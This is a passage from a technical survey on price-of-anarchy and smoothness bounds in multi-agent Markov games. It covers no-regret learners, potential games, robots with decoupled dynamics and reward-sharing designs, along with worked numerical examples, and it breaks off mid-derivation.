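The left-hand side has one term instead of a sum because only the learner deviates. Let R(T) be the learner's regret against the best fixed policy, given the policies that the partner actually used. The routing proof for learners then gives the usual factor of λ/(1 + μ). A correction is needed because an episode has only M rounds, and the early ones depend on the starting state. Let ω be the mixing time, defined so that the difference between any two distributions over states shrinks to at most e^(−1/ω) times its size in each round. The average reward V̄ over all episodes then satisfies

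V̄ ≥ λ/(1 + μ) · OPT − R(T)/((1 + μ)T) − 2(1 + λ/(1 + μ)) / (M(1 − e^(−1/ω))),

where OPT is the best average reward the two agents could achieve together.

In the machine example, a learner who always presses gets at least 0.75 per round, and the optimum is 0.9. The game is therefore (5/6, 0)-smooth, and the price of anarchy is at most 1.2. If the partner never presses, the average is exactly 0.75, so this bound is tight. Differences between distributions shrink to at most 0.8 times their size each round, so with episodes of 1,000 rounds the mixing term is about 0.018.

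The μ in this definition turns out to add nothing. Setting π₁ = π₁* and rearranging gives

η(π₁*, π₂) ≥ λ/(1 + μ) · η(π₁*, π₂*) for every π₂.

So the game is smooth exactly when the learner has a policy that secures a fixed share of the optimum whatever the partner does. A learner without regret then gets at least this share, by the theorem. This bound is similar to the guarantee for valid utility games in which some firms behave arbitrarily. The bound is useful if the learner can do most of the task alone, but not if the task needs both agents. If the machine started only when both pressed, a partner who never pressed would keep it stopped, and the learner would still have no regret.

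Radanovic and colleagues also derive smoothness from the partner's influence on the transitions, for rewards that depend only on the state. Let D be the largest total absolute change the partner can make to the next-state probabilities. The partner can lower the average reward by at most D/(1 − e^(−1/ω)). If D = 0.1 and differences halve every round, the loss is at most 0.2, so with an optimum of 0.8 the learner can secure 75% of it. But this bound is often very loose. In the machine example D is 1.2, so the bound is 1.2/0.2 = 6, although the rewards never exceed 1 and the true loss is 0.15.

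### How slowly the partner must change

The learner still needs an algorithm with low regret. Radanovic and colleagues propose one that runs a copy of optimistic follow-the-regularized-leader in each state, using the long-run values of the actions there as payoffs. These values go out of date as the partner's policy changes, so the learner uses only the last Γ episodes. It also averages the strategies computed from windows of every length up to Γ. This prevents abrupt changes in its own policy, which a human partner might not like.

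Let ρ be the largest change in the partner's policy from one episode to the next. Up to constants, the regret is at most

T·Γ^(−3/4) + ρ·T·Γ.

A short window makes the first term large because the learner has little data, while a long window makes the second term large because much of the data describes policies the partner no longer uses. If ρ is of order T^(−c), the best window is of order T^(4c/7), and regret is of order T^(1 − 3c/7). Once c reaches 7/4, regret is of order T^(1/4) and does not improve further.

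For example, a partner who learns with steps of size 1/√T has c = 1/2. Average regret then falls like T^(−3/14), so halving it takes about 25 times as many episodes. The constants also grow roughly like ω⁶, where ω is the mixing time, so doubling ω can multiply the bound by about 64.

The theorem requires c > 0, so the partner's changes must shrink as the number of episodes grows. Radanovic and colleagues prove that every efficient algorithm needs this condition if learning parity with noise is hard. In that problem, each example is a string of bits, and its label indicates whether a hidden subset of the bits contains an odd number of ones. Some labels are wrong, and the learner has to predict the labels of new examples. The best algorithm they cite takes time 2^(O(n/log n)) for n bits.

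An earlier result reduced a version of this problem to finding good paths through a layered network whose links and rewards change every episode. Radanovic and colleagues turn the network into a team game. The states are the nodes, the learner chooses where to go next, and the partner's policy determines which links exist and their rewards. In every state, the partner waits with probability 1 − ρ and otherwise takes the action that encodes the current network. A completely new network therefore changes the partner's policy only by order ρ.

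The waiting slows progress through the network, which reduces the average reward by a factor of order ρ. If ρ is fixed at 1%, regret that is linear in T in the path problem remains linear in the team game. An efficient no-regret learner for the team game would then also solve the path problem, and therefore the parity problem. But if ρ shrinks as T grows, the average reward shrinks too, and the argument no longer works.

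The obstacle is computational. After each episode, the learner knows enough to calculate what any policy would have earned, so it could run exponential weights with every policy, or a fine grid of them, as a separate action. But with 30 states and two actions per state, there are already about a billion deterministic policies.

### Potential games with states

A single learner can guarantee only what it could secure whatever the other players do. Stronger results need more than one player to respond to the others, and most work on this concerns Markov potential games. In these games, a reward t rounds from now usually counts γᵗ times as much as the same reward today, where γ is the discount factor.

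A Markov game is a Markov potential game if a single function Φ of the joint policy and the starting state satisfies

Φ(π) − Φ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = Vᵢ(π) − Vᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

for every player, every pair of policies and every starting state. This is the normal-form condition with long-run values in place of single-round payoffs. If all players share one reward, their common value is a potential.

A Markov game can have a potential in every state without being a Markov potential game, as Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021) point out in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*. Suppose Ann and Ben each choose heads or tails in the first state and earn nothing there. If their choices match, they move to a state where Ann earns 1, and otherwise to one where Ben earns 1. Each state has a potential because no action changes the current reward. But over the whole game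 Ann wants to match and Ben does not, so one of them can always gain by switching. These improving moves form a cycle, which is impossible in a game with a potential. Conversely, a Markov potential game can contain states in which the players' current interests are directly opposed, as long as later rewards make up for it.

Leonardos and colleagues prove that every Markov potential game has a Nash equilibrium in deterministic policies. They also show that players who each follow the gradient of their own value reach an approximate equilibrium in polynomial time, even when they must estimate the gradient from samples. They leave the price of anarchy for future work.

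Convergence alone guarantees little about welfare, because even players with identical interests can have several equilibria, as Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2022) note in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Decentralized Softmax Gradient Play*. The earlier game with payoffs 1 and K is a single-state Markov potential game whose price of anarchy over pure equilibria is K.

States can make the price of anarchy worse. Suppose the machine starts, with probability 0.9, only if both agents press. Never pressing is then an equilibrium, because an agent who presses alone gains nothing. Starting from a stopped machine, each agent's value is 0 in this equilibrium, but with γ = 0.95 it would be 17.1 if both always pressed. The price of anarchy is therefore infinite, even though actions never affect the current reward and every action is optimal within a single round. If a stopped machine earned 0.1 per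 round, the price of anarchy would be about 8.7.

As in the three-driver game, this bad equilibrium is fragile, but it becomes strict if every press costs the team a little.

### Smoothness of values

Chen and colleagues call a Markov game (α, β)-smooth if, for every starting state and every two joint policies π and π′,

Σᵢ Vᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ α·V(π′) − β·V(π),

where V is the sum of the players' values. Each term on the left is the value to player i of switching alone to π′ᵢ for the rest of the game.

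The bound for near-equilibria takes two lines. Suppose each player already has at least 1 − ε times the value of their best response. (The definition in the paper has this factor on the wrong side, but the proof uses the correct version.) With π* as the optimal joint policy,

V(π) ≥ (1 − ε)·Σᵢ Vᵢ(π*ᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

≥ (1 − ε)·[α·V(π*) − β·V(π)].

The price of anarchy is therefore at most

(1 + (1 − ε)β) / ((1 − ε)α).

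For α = β = 1 this is 2 at an exact equilibrium and about 2.11 at ε = 0.1.

The proof does not need a potential. It treats each policy as one action in a very large normal-form game, where value smoothness is Roughgarden's inequality. The argument for learners also applies, so if players repeat the game in episodes and have vanishing regret against every Markov policy, their average welfare satisfies the same bound with ε = 0. Carryover within an episode therefore does not, in principle, prevent a smoothness proof. But the players need an efficient way to achieve such low regret, which the parity result makes doubtful when the other players can change their policies freely, and someone still has to verify the inequality.

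### Why the inequality is hard to verify

In the version of the machine that needs both agents, let π be never pressing and π* always pressing. Neither agent achieves anything by switching alone, so the left-hand side and V(π) are both 0. The inequality becomes 0 ≥ 34.2α, so α must be zero and the bound is vacuous.

In routing, the proof compares loads on each link and adds up the results. Adding up over states does not work here in general, even if an inequality between current rewards holds in every state, because the three terms of the inequality weight the states differently. The left-hand side weights each state by how often play visits it after one player switches, and the terms on the right weight it by how often play visits it under π′ and under π. These frequencies can be completely different, as in the machine example. They are the same if actions do not affect transitions, but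 then there is no carryover. *Markov Games with Decoupled Dynamics* (2023) checks smoothness on stage rewards instead, for agents who each control only their own state.

There are also many policies to check. In a normal-form game, checking pure outcomes is enough because expected payoffs are linear in each player's probabilities. A value function is generally not linear in the probabilities a policy uses in different states, so checking only the deterministic policies may not be enough. Three players with two actions each in each of ten states already have about a billion deterministic joint policies, and the inequality has to hold for every pair of them.

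### A sufficient condition that almost no game meets

Chen and colleagues try to avoid this by checking rewards and transitions separately. Let M(π) be the matrix whose entries give the expected discounted number of visits to each state from each starting state. If r is a vector with one reward per state, M(π)r gives the corresponding values. Their condition on rewards is that, in every state,

λ·r(π′) ≤ Σᵢ rᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≤ μ·r(π),

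where r(π) is the players' total expected reward. Their condition on transitions is that

M(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ)r ≥ κ·M(π′)r − ν·M(π)r

for every player i, every two joint policies and every real vector r. If both conditions hold, the game is smooth with α = κλ and β = μν.

The phrase "every real vector" makes the second condition far too strong. Applying it to r and then to −r gives two opposite inequalities, so the two sides must be equal. If r is the same in every state, all three products are equal, so κ − ν = 1. If player i keeps their current policy in π′ and only the others change theirs, the left-hand side is M(π)r, and the equality reduces to M(π) = M(π′). The other players therefore cannot affect how often play visits any state. Since this is true for every i, no player can affect the transitions.

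Chen and colleagues presented the paper at ICML workshops in 2022 and do not seem to have published a corrected version. But if the rewards are never negative, a simple repair is to require the condition only for non-negative r, or equivalently for each entry of the matrices separately. This is enough because their proof applies the condition only to vectors of rewards.

This weaker condition has a clear meaning. Choosing π′ as before now gives

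M(π′) ≤ (1 + ν)/κ · M(π).

So when the players other than i change their policies, the expected visits to any state can rise by a factor of at most (1 + ν)/κ. Let C be the largest such factor in the game. If C is finite, the condition always holds with κ = 1/C and ν = 0, because the policies (π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) and π′ differ only in what the other players do. The price of anarchy is then at most

C/λ.

No other choice of κ and ν gives a better bound. Setting ν = 0 also removes the need for the upper limit on rewards, which fails whenever the players currently earn nothing and one of them could earn something by switching.

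In the original machine example with γ = 0.95, C is about 2.33. Starting from a stopped machine, the expected discounted number of stopped rounds is 2.9 if both agents press and 6.7 if one gives up. The rewards depend only on the state, so λ = 1 and the bound is 2.33. The true price of anarchy is 1, because pressing helps whatever the other agent does. In the version that needs both agents, one agent can keep a stopped machine from ever running, so C is infinite and there is no bound.

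The repaired condition therefore covers games in which, whichever player is left out, the others together have little control over the state. Like the similar influence condition for two agents, it guarantees little when teamwork matters most.

### Best responses, one player at a time

Chen and colleagues also bound welfare before play reaches an equilibrium, following Roughgarden's result for potential games. At each step, the player with the most to gain switches to a best response, and play stops when every player has at least 1 − ε times their best-response value. They assume an (α, β)-smooth Markov potential game in which 0 < Φ(π) ≤ V(π) for every joint policy and state.

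Choose any σ > 0, and call a policy good if

V(π) ≥ α/((1 + β)(1 + σ)) · V(π*).

According to the theorem, the number of policies that are not good among the first T is at most

log_ρ(Φmax/Φ₀) − T·log_ρ(1/(1 − ε)), where ρ = (1 − ε)(1 + σ(1 + β)/N).

Here N is the number of players, and Φ₀ and Φmax are the initial and highest possible potentials. The formula makes sense only if ρ > 1.

As in Roughgarden's proof, each switch away from a policy that is not good multiplies the potential by a guaranteed factor, here at least 1 + σ(1 + β)/N.

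The term with T comes from the claim that the potential also rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − ε) after every good policy. This is true for a team with one shared reward if Φ is the common value. But the proof replaces the moving player's gain with the change in everyone's total value, and these can differ in other games. For example, a player with a tiny value could double it and hardly change the potential.

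Without this step, the potential still never falls, so the number of policies that are not good is at most about

ln(Φmax/Φ₀) / ln(1 + σ(1 + β)/N).

For five players with α = β = 1, σ = 0.1 and a potential that can grow by a factor of 100, this is 117. All other policies have a ratio of at most 2.2. In a team with a shared reward, welfare never falls during this process, so every policy after the first good one is also good.

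Finding an exact best response means solving a planning problem, so Chen and colleagues approximate it with natural policy gradient. This method multiplies the probability of each action in a state by exp(ηA), where η is a step size and A, the action's advantage, is how much better the action is than the policy's average, counting future rewards. This amounts to running exponential weights in every state with advantages as payoffs. The theory requires at least 4/((1 − γ)²ε) of these updates per best response, or 16,000 for γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.1.

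### Three gradient methods in a coordination game

Chen and colleagues tested their methods on teams of two, three and five agents. Each agent has a local state of 0 or 1 and chooses 0 or 1. Its next local state matches its choice with probability 0.9. The team earns 3 if all or nearly all agents are in state 0, 2 if all or nearly all are in state 1, and 0 or 1 if they are more evenly split.

The experiments compared ordinary policy gradient, natural policy gradient with all agents updating at once, and natural policy gradient with only the agent with the largest gain updating. When each policy was a table of action probabilities for each state, simultaneous natural gradient converged fastest and had the highest welfare overall, averaged over ten random starts. The one-at-a-time version came second and ordinary gradient last. Neural network policies did better than tabular policies trained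 with ordinary gradient, but with five agents even the best network did clearly worse than simultaneous natural gradient.

So the method with the welfare bound did not perform best in practice. The one-at-a-time version also used between 1 and 50 updates per best response, far fewer than the theory requires.

The experiment provides little evidence about the bound. Chen and colleagues do not report α or β for this game, and the game's states hardly matter, because an agent's next local state depends only on its latest choice. With two agents, if both choose 0 they earn an expected 0.81·3 + 0.01·2 = 2.45 in the next round. If both choose 1 they earn 1.65, and if they differ they earn 0.45. It is therefore an equilibrium for both always to choose 1, and with γ = 0.95 and a random starting state its ratio is about 1.47. The methods must reach the better of two equilibria, much as in the game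 with payoffs 1 and K.

### Games that almost have a potential

Few realistic games are known to be Markov potential games. Guo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Markov α-Potential Games*, observe that it is hard to certify such a game or construct its potential except in special cases, such as identical payoffs. They therefore define Markov α-potential games, in which a player's change in value from switching policy differs from the change in the potential Φ by at most α. This α is unrelated to the smoothness constant. Every Markov game with finitely many states and actions satisfies the definition for some α, and Markov potential games are the case α = 0.

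Any joint policy that maximises Φ is a Nash equilibrium up to an error of α, so the idea is useful when α is small. For congestion games in which the total load affects the next state and each of N players contributes 1/N of the traffic, Guo and colleagues prove a bound on α that shrinks as N grows. For teams whose members' rewards differ from a common reward by at most κ, they prove that α ≤ 2κ/(1 − γ)², which is 80 when κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.95. If the common reward lies between 0 and 1, the team's value never exceeds 20, so a bound of 80 is useless. Comparing values directly gives a smaller bound, because each player's value differs from the team's by at most κ/(1 − γ). This implies that α ≤ 2κ/(1 − γ), which is 4 for the same κ and γ.

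Guo and colleagues measure learning by Nash regret, the average over episodes of the most any player could have gained by switching policy. When Nash regret is small, most of the policies the players used are close to equilibrium. For projected gradient ascent, their bound on Nash regret goes to zero as T grows if α = 0. Otherwise it levels off at an amount that depends on N²α. The bound assumes that players know the exact values of their actions.

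*High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (Etesami, September 2026) proves bounds for players who see only their own realised costs. If players hold their policies fixed while they collect data, Nash regret falls like T^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors. If they update after every round, using a single observation and without restarting the game, it falls like T^(−2/15), so halving this term takes about 180 times as many rounds. Both bounds also include errors that more data does not remove, which depend on α, on bias in the players' estimates and on how strongly one player's action affects the next state.

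These results prove that players approach equilibrium, but they prove nothing about welfare. Low Nash regret implies low external regret against Markov policies, so it would give a welfare bound in any game with value smoothness, but neither paper establishes the smoothness inequality. In the version of the machine that needs both agents, α is 0, and two agents who never press have zero Nash regret but earn nothing because the machine stays stopped.

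## Agents that each control only their own state

Smoothness of long-run values was hard to verify in the last section because an agent that switched policies could change the states the other agents visited. In *Markov Games with Decoupled Dynamics*, Runyu Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by studying games in which each agent's next state depends only on its own current state and action.

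The main example is a team of robots that move around a grid to watch valuable cells. A robot's next position depends on where it is and which way it tries to move. Its reward also depends on the other robots, because a second robot watching the same cell adds nothing.

Home batteries fit this model better than the examples in earlier sections. *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (Etesami, 2026) describes households that store solar energy and buy the rest of their electricity from the grid. Each household's stored energy depends on its own consumption and sunshine, while the price of electricity depends on total demand. The earlier budgeted auctions and packet queues do not fit because a bidder's remaining money depends on rival bids and a queue's backlog depends on which servers the other queues use.

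In the model of Zhang and colleagues, an episode lasts H steps and the agents' starting states are independent. Agent i's reward rᵢ and the welfare v at each step may depend on all agents' states and actions. Each agent uses a local policy, which chooses an action based only on the agent's own state and the step number, so agents do not react to one another's states. Let Jᵢ(π) be agent i's expected total reward under the joint policy π, and let W(π) be the expected total welfare. The optimum is the highest W(π) that any combination of local policies achieves.

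### Checking one step at a time

Write xᵢ for agent i's state and action together, and x for those of all agents. The game is smooth in the generalised sense if, at every step and for every x and x*,

Σᵢ [rᵢ(x) − rᵢ(x*ᵢ, x₋ᵢ)] ≤ (1 + μ)·v(x) − λ·v(x*).

If the rewards add up to welfare, this is the usual smoothness condition for payoffs. The generalised version also allows rewards that don't, which helps when a designer chooses how to reward the robots.

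The inequality treats states as if agents could choose them directly. It compares a robot's reward in its current cell with its reward in any other cell, even one ten moves away. Checking it requires only the reward and welfare functions, not transition probabilities or long-run values. This is much less work than comparing policies, since with 49 cells, four moves and ten steps, each robot has about 10²⁹⁵ deterministic local policies.

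### The proof

Let π be a Nash equilibrium in local policies and π* an optimal combination of local policies. Let xʰ be the states and actions at step h under π, and let x*ʰ be an independent draw of the same quantities under π*. Then

0 ≤ Σᵢ [Jᵢ(π) − Jᵢ(π*ᵢ, π₋ᵢ)]

= Σₕ E Σᵢ [rᵢ(xʰ) − rᵢ(x*ᵢʰ, x₋ᵢʰ)]

≤ Σₕ E [(1 + μ)·v(xʰ) − λ·v(x*ʰ)]

= (1 + μ)·W(π) − λ·W(π*).

The first inequality holds because no agent gains by switching alone to its part of π*. The later one follows from applying smoothness at each step and averaging over the draws. Rearranging gives a price of anarchy of at most (1 + μ)/λ, the same bound as in a one-shot game.

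Only the first equality needs separate dynamics. Suppose robot 1 alone switches to its part of the optimal policy. The other robots do not react to it, and it cannot affect where they go, so their trajectories have the same distribution as before. Robot 1's own trajectory has the distribution it would have if every robot had switched, and it is independent of the others' trajectories. The states and actions after the switch are therefore distributed exactly like x*₁ʰ combined with x₋₁ʰ, the combinations that the smoothness inequality covers.

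This step fails in the machine example from the last section, where one agent's button presses change the state for both.

### Why prices of anarchy do not add up

It might seem enough to know the price of anarchy of each step's game. Runyu Zhang and colleagues show that it is not, using two agents and three steps. At the first step, each agent chooses A or B and earns nothing. A puts the agent in state X for the other two steps, and B puts it in state Y. Both agents then receive the same reward, which is also the welfare:

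| States | Reward at step 2 | Reward at step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in X | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| One in X, one in Y | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both in Y | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Suppose first that the agents could choose X or Y separately at each step. At step 2, the worst equilibrium is for both to randomise evenly, which gives an average of 1 instead of the optimal 2, so the price of anarchy is 2. At step 3, Y is dominant and it is optimal for both to choose it, so the price of anarchy is 1.

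But the agents make one choice for both steps. If each chooses A with probability 3/4, then A gives an agent 3/4·2 + 1/4·1 = 7/4 and B gives 3/4·1 + 1/4·4 = 7/4. This is an equilibrium, and the optimum is 4, so the price of anarchy is 16/7 ≈ 2.29, which is higher than at either step.

The 3/4 mixture is not an equilibrium of either step's game. At step 2 an agent would do better by 1 in state X, and at step 3 it would do better by 1 in state Y, so the two incentives cancel. The agents average 5/4 at step 2, which is better than that step's worst equilibrium. At step 3 they average only 1/2 out of a possible 2. The price of 1 does not bound this outcome because it is not an equilibrium of that step's game.

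The gap can be much larger. Suppose the reward at step 2 is 1 if both agents are in X, 0.1 if they differ and 0 if both are in Y, and the rewards at step 3 are 0, 0.1 and 100 in the same three cases. Taken alone, each step has a dominant choice that leads to its optimum, so its price of anarchy is 1. But the totals over the two steps are 1, 0.2 and 100, and both agents choosing A is an equilibrium with a total of 1, so the price of anarchy of the whole game is at least 100.

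If two steps satisfy the smoothness inequality with the same λ and μ, so does their sum, because the inequality holds for all pairs of outcomes and not just at equilibria. In the original example, both steps satisfy it with λ = 1 and μ = 2, which gives a bound of 3. In the example with a reward of 100, the best smoothness bound for step 3 is about 1,000, even though that step's price of anarchy is 1.

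### Three ways to reward the robots

In the covering game, welfare at each step is the total value of the cells that at least one robot watches. Zhang and colleagues compare three reward designs:

- Identical interest: every robot receives the whole team's welfare.
- Marginal contribution: a robot receives the value of the cells that only it watches.
- Utility sharing: a robot receives a share f(k) of a cell's value if k robots watch it, where f decreases with k.

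Marginal contribution is the special case of utility sharing with f(1) = 1 and all other shares zero, so one calculation covers both. Suppose k ≥ 1 robots now watch a cell of value 1, and at least one robot watches it at the optimum. The robots now earn k·f(k) from the cell in total. If a robot switches to its optimal position and watches the cell from there, it shares the cell with at most k others and earns at least f(k + 1). The cell therefore adds at most k·f(k) − f(k + 1) to the left-hand side of the inequality. With λ = 1, it adds (1 + μ) − 1 = μ to the right-hand side. If f(1) = 1 and μ is at least the largest value of k·f(k) − f(k + 1), the inequality also holds for all other cells.

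For marginal contribution this largest value is 1, so the price of anarchy is at most 2. Splitting a cell's value equally gives a bound of 2 − 1/n for n robots, which is only slightly lower in a large team. The best-performing rule in the paper comes from Martin Gairing's work on one-shot covering games. Its first three shares are 1, 0.418 and 0.254, and k·f(k) − f(k + 1) equals 1/(e − 1) ≈ 0.58 for every k, so the price of anarchy is at most e/(e − 1) ≈ 1.58.

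Identical interest has the same equilibria as marginal contribution, because a robot cannot influence the welfare that the others would produce without it. Its price of anarchy is therefore also at most 2. This also requires separate dynamics, because otherwise a robot's moves could change where the others go.

### Learning an equilibrium

All three designs give each step a potential, which here covers changes to a robot's state as well as its action. With separate dynamics and local policies, the expected sum of these potentials over the steps is a potential for the whole game. This is not true of Markov games in general; Ann and Ben's matching game in the last section is a counterexample.

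Runyu Zhang and colleagues use the potential to design a learning algorithm called multi-agent soft policy iteration. The agents first act at random for many episodes so that each can estimate its own transition probabilities. They then play their current policies for a batch of episodes, and each agent estimates its average reward for every action in each of its own states. It uses these estimates to find its best action in each state, working backwards from the last step. It then moves its policy slightly towards those actions, and the agents start a new batch.

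The small steps matter because agents who all switch fully to their best responses can keep miscoordinating, as Ann and Ben did when they changed links at the same time. To estimate rewards, each agent must also be able to calculate, after each episode, what its other actions would have earned given what the others actually did. This is easy in the covering game, where rewards depend only on positions.

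Let the Nash gap be the total amount that the agents could gain by each switching alone. With high probability, at least one of the policies the algorithm produces has a Nash gap of at most ε after a number of episodes of order

n⁴H⁷/(c⁶ε⁴) + n²S²A²H⁶/(c⁴ε²),

ignoring logarithms, where S and A are the largest numbers of local states and actions. (The paper's summary of this result has H⁴/c² in the second term, but its theorem requires H⁶/c⁴.) At such a policy, the welfare guarantee is lower than at an exact equilibrium by at most ε/(1 + μ).

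The exploration assumption requires every agent to visit each of its states with probability at least c at every step, whatever policy it uses. A robot that always starts in the same corner violates this at the first step. The paper acknowledges that the assumption is stronger than usual.

They tested the algorithm with three robots on a 7 × 7 grid for ten steps, with nine treasures in three of the corners. The robots started in random cells and sometimes moved in a random direction. Under all three reward designs, the Nash gap fell almost to zero and welfare reached about 50, compared with an optimum of about 70. The ratio of optimum to welfare, about 1.4, is within both bounds, but it describes the equilibria the robots reached, not the worst ones. Utility sharing has a stronger guarantee, but its results were not visibly different from those of the other designs.

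The theory does not explain this speed. The paper's value of c for this grid is (1/49)·(1/6)¹⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, which makes the sample bound larger than 10⁶⁵ episodes even for ε = 1, while the simulation used 82,000. With the step sizes in the theorem, 40 rounds of updates would have moved the policies only about 6% of the way towards the best actions, so the simulation probably used larger steps.

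### The bound for low-regret agents

Zhang and colleagues prove their welfare bound for Nash equilibria and leave coarse correlated equilibria to future work. The extension turns out to be short. Suppose the agents play T episodes with local policies π¹, …, πᵀ, and let Regᵢ(T) be agent i's regret against its best fixed local policy. Within each episode the agents' trajectories are still independent, so everything in the proof after the first inequality holds with πᵗ in place of π:

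Σᵢ [Jᵢ(πᵗ) − Jᵢ(π*ᵢ, π₋ᵢᵗ)] ≤ (1 + μ)·W(πᵗ) − λ·W(π*).

Summed over the episodes, the left-hand side is at least −Σᵢ Regᵢ(T). Therefore

(1/T) Σₜ W(πᵗ) ≥ λ/(1 + μ) · W(π*) − Σᵢ Regᵢ(T) / ((1 + μ)T).

If regret grows more slowly than T, the price of anarchy is again at most (1 + μ)/λ. The same argument covers a mediator who draws one local policy for each agent before the episode starts, but not one who watches the agents and changes the recommendations during the episode.

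Garrido-Merchán lists as an open problem whether a smoothness condition on each state can produce a welfare bound for independent learners in Markov games, and how much worse the constant would be. When agents have separate dynamics and local policies, the condition does produce a bound, with the same constant.

Low regret is also easier to achieve when each agent controls only its own state. The parity result in the last section relied on a partner who could change how the learner's state evolved. Here, other agents can change only the learner's rewards, and there are efficient algorithms with low regret for that setting.

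Etesami gives such an algorithm for agents who play one continuing game without episodes. It works with the fraction of time that an agent spends on each state-action pair, as does *Learning Stationary Nash Equilibrium Policies in n-Player Stochastic Games with Independent Chains* (2022). When the others' policies are fixed, an agent's long-run average reward is linear in these fractions, just as a player's expected payoff in a normal-form game is linear in that player's probabilities. After every step, the agent adjusts the fractions using the reward it received and keeps them consistent with what it has learned about its own transitions.

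Each agent sees only its own states, actions and rewards. With high probability, its average regret against every fixed local policy that keeps exploring falls like 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors. Etesami does not discuss welfare, but this regret bound can be used directly in the argument above, with long-run averages in place of episode totals. The result also covers games without a potential, where finding a Nash equilibrium can be computationally intractable even though each agent controls its own state.

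The guarantee depends on the size of each agent's own state space, not on the number of joint states, but it can still take an extremely large number of steps before it applies. For robots with 49 cells and four moves, the theorem requires more than 9 × 10²³ steps.

### What the agents can see

The paper describes the restriction to local policies as a major limitation, because real robots can often see their neighbours. The restriction affects both the optimum and the equilibria.

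A team that shares information can do better than the best local policies. Suppose two robots each work with probability 1/2, and one site is worth 2 and another is worth 1. With full information, a lone working robot goes to the better site and two working robots cover both, for an average of 1/2·2 + 1/4·3 = 1.75. With local policies, where each robot knows only whether it works itself, the best average is 1.5.

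The bound of (1 + μ)/λ nevertheless holds against the fully informed optimum. A robot cannot follow that policy without seeing the others, but it can copy how often the policy takes each action in each of the robot's own states. Because the robot's transitions depend only on its own state and action, it then visits each state and takes each action there exactly as often as under the fully informed optimum. The left-hand side of the proof uses only these frequencies for one robot at a time, so x* can come from a policy that coordinates the robots.

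This agrees with a planning result by Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Reward*. They choose local policies one agent at a time, each maximising what that agent adds to the agents before it. If an extra agent adds less to a larger team, as in the covering game, the team's reward is at least half of the fully informed optimum, apart from a small sampling error. For single-step games with private information, *The power of mediators* (2025) proves that the price of anarchy of valid utility games is at most 2 when the players' information is independent. This bound also covers a form of coarse correlated equilibrium.

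Equilibria need separate treatment because agents who see one another can make threats. Suppose three robots start at a charger. At each step, each robot can go to site A, site B or the charger. Each site is worth 1 when at least one robot watches it, and each robot's reward is its marginal contribution. The optimal total value is 2 per step.

If the robots can see and remember one another's positions, they may all stay at the charger until three steps remain. They then take turns resting while the other two watch the sites, so each earns 2 in total. If a robot leaves the charger early, the other two occupy both sites for the rest of the episode. The robot that left earns 1 once and nothing afterwards, which is less than the 2 it would have earned by waiting. The threat is credible because the robots that carry it out earn 1 per step.

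Total welfare is 6 instead of 2H, so the ratio is H/3, or 10 for an episode of 30 steps. With local policies, the price of anarchy of the same game is at most 2. The bound therefore requires that agents not react to one another during an episode, in addition to having separate dynamics.

### Agents that get in each other's way

Real robots sometimes block one another, so their dynamics are only approximately separate. *Scalable Planning in Multi-Agent MDPs* (Sahabandu, Niu and colleagues, 2021) measures how far the dynamics are from separate with a number δ. It is the most that the other agents' states and actions can change the probability that one agent's next state falls in any given set. When δ is zero, the dynamics are separate.

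When a team's reward has diminishing returns in the agents' actions and the agents' dynamics are separate, local policies that no single agent can improve achieve at least half of the optimal average reward. When δ is positive, this guarantee falls by at least 4Rκmδ, where R is the highest reward, m is the number of agents and κ measures how strongly long-run behaviour reacts to changes in the transitions. For three agents with R = κ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the loss is 0.6 out of a maximum reward of 1, which leaves no useful guarantee.

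Their algorithm did much better than this in practice. In nine small problems where robots hindered one another when heading for the same cell, it found local policies that earned at least 91% of a fully informed planner's reward. The robots shared a reward, and the algorithm searched for good policies rather than the worst equilibrium, so the results do not measure the price of anarchy.

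## General-sum Markov games: why no comparable bound is known

In a general-sum Markov game, the players' rewards can be related in any way, and every player's action can affect the next state. Existing bounds rely on extra structure, such as a game that never changes, separate dynamics or the particular rules of an auction. *Dynamics and Convergences for Markov Coevolutionary Opinion Formation Games* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes price-of-anarchy bounds for general-sum Markov games as unknown.

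### What is false and what is unknown

No single constant bounds the price of anarchy for all general-sum Markov games. The earlier coordination game with payoffs 1 and K is a Markov game with one state, and its price of anarchy is K, which can be arbitrarily large.

It is unknown whether some natural class of Markov games has a bound comparable to the 5/2 for routing. A comparable result would need to

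- cover games in which several players jointly control the next state,
- rest on a condition that one can check from the rewards and transition probabilities, without computing long-run values for every pair of joint policies,
- give a constant that does not grow with the number of states or the length of an episode, and
- apply to play that learners can reach efficiently.

Value smoothness gives a bound for learners but fails the second requirement, and games with separate dynamics fail the first. Packet queues and budgeted auctions have good bounds even though players jointly control the state. But the proofs rely on rules specific to those settings, such as serving the oldest packet first or making winners pay their bids, and nobody has derived a general condition from these proofs.

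### Harm that passes through the state

Suppose player 1 chooses L or R, and neither player receives a reward at that step. Player 2 never has a choice. L leads to a state that gives player 1 a reward of 1 and player 2 a reward of 0. R leads to a state that gives player 1 a reward of 0.9 and player 2 a reward of 100. In both cases, the episode then ends.

Player 1 picks L, so welfare is 1. The optimum is 100.9, and so is the price of anarchy.

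Checking the states one at a time does not reveal this. All actions in the first state earn the same immediate reward, and nobody has a choice in the other two, so every stage game has a price of anarchy of 1. The whole game even has a potential, player 1's value.

The reward of 100 could instead be spread over 100 rounds after R, with player 2 earning 1 in each. The ratio can therefore grow with the length of the episode even if no single-round reward exceeds 1.

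Every stage game here satisfies the smoothness inequality with λ = 1 and μ = 0. If one could add these inequalities up over an episode, the price of the whole game would be 1. But the smoothness proof starts from the values that the players would get by switching alone to the optimal policy:

Σᵢ Vᵢ(π*ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = 0.9 + 0.

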